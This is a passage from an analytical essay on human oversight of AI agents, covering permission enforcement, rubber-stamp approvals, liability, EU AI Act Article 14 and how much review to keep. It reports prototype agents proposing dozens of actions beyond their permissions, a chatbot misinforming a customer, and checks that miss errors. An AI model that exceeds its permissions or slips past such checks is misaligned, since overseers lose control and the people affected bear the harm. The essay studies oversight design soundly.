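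A program can enforce limits on an agent's permissions very reliably, but this protects people only if the agent can't change those limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes software in which an AI model may coordinate other agents and ask for wider permissions, but can't grant them. A fixed program checks each request against a written specification, and any change to that specification needs approval from outside the system. In tests of a prototype where every agent was shown all the tools, agents in three scenarios proposed 56, 45 and 86 actions beyond their permissions, and the software refused them all.

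The prototype also shows that a record of approval may prove little. Its runs averaged between one and nine human review points, depending on the scenario, and a script approved every one so that the tests could finish. The researchers disclosed this, but in a company's log, a clerk who approved everything without reading would look the same as a careful one.

**Answering for harm.** A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Pal and Bhattacharya cite the case because liability fell on the company, not the software. An AI model has no money to compensate anyone and no licence to lose, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it does, even if it makes fewer mistakes than an employee would.

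Requiring an employee's approval can obscure who is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. If a clerk approves 300 payments a day and can't recognise the wrong ones, her approval prevents very little harm but gives the company someone to blame. It is fairer to hold responsible the people who chose the agent's limits, decided which checks to pay for and could have stopped it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

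The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the EU AI Act's human oversight provision, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Many systems for recruitment and credit scoring are high-risk, but a program that only refunds billing errors probably would not be.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The person in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

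- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

*EU AI Act human oversight* adds that under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must ensure its overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every step, and it sets no minimum catch rate. A company could therefore train its reviewers about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they could still miss most errors. The power to reverse an output also doesn't help once an email has been sent.

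The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps a lot if both are good at the task, but two independent reviewers with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers would together catch only about 25% of errors. In the earlier example, that would raise the largest acceptable loss from €200 to about €265.

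Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The obligations for high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Until then, a company that wants effective oversight has to define it itself.

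### The case for fewer approvals

Many approvals can't change the decision, or come from people who can't detect the error, but each one still delays the work and takes up attention. Luo and Leon-Garcia argue that an agent should do routine work within its limits without review, because too many review requests cancel the benefit of delegating and can make the reviews worse.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that indiscriminate checking can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. They ran an agent on 100 simulated tasks in an environment of everyday apps, once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones. Without any checks, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks and did harm in 19.5%. When it checked everything it could, harm fell to 8.5%, but it completed only 11% of the tasks. With their selective gate, it completed 28% and did harm in 10%, so it kept most of the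 reduction in harm and lost far fewer completed tasks. The checks were queries to software, not questions to people, and with so few tasks the exact figures are uncertain.

The strongest objection to removing approval prompts is that reviewers sometimes catch a mistake nobody foresaw, which a rule or a sample check may miss. This is a good reason to remove prompts gradually. A company can plant errors to find the kinds of prompt where its reviewers catch almost nothing, and drop those first.

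### The case against full autonomy

People should still have a role even if an AI judge catches far more dangerous commands than they do. The judge missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's earlier test. With that miss rate and the other figures unchanged, the largest acceptable loss falls from €1,740 to about €1,130. Every checker that sometimes passes a wrong step has such a limit. For some steps, the possible loss will exceed it, and a fully autonomous agent would have to refuse them or take a risk that the check doesn't justify.

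The losses (L) are also hard to specify in advance. Wang and colleagues' simulations leave out damage to reputations, delayed effects and harm to people downstream. An agent that follows the rule will ignore any harm missing from L, so a person needs to be able to notice such harm, stop the agent and change the figures.

Full autonomy also erodes the expertise needed to check agents' work. In the model behind *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, people gain experience through routine work or simulated practice, and lose it over time. If agents take over half of the routine work and nobody practises in simulations instead, experience eventually falls by half. Verification then costs twice as much at the same wage, so some tasks become too expensive to check. The model is too simple to predict how fast this would happen, but it suggests a practical remedy. A company can keep assigning some refunds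 and contracts to junior staff to do by hand, even when the agent would be cheaper, so that in five years it still has people who can spot the agent's mistakes.
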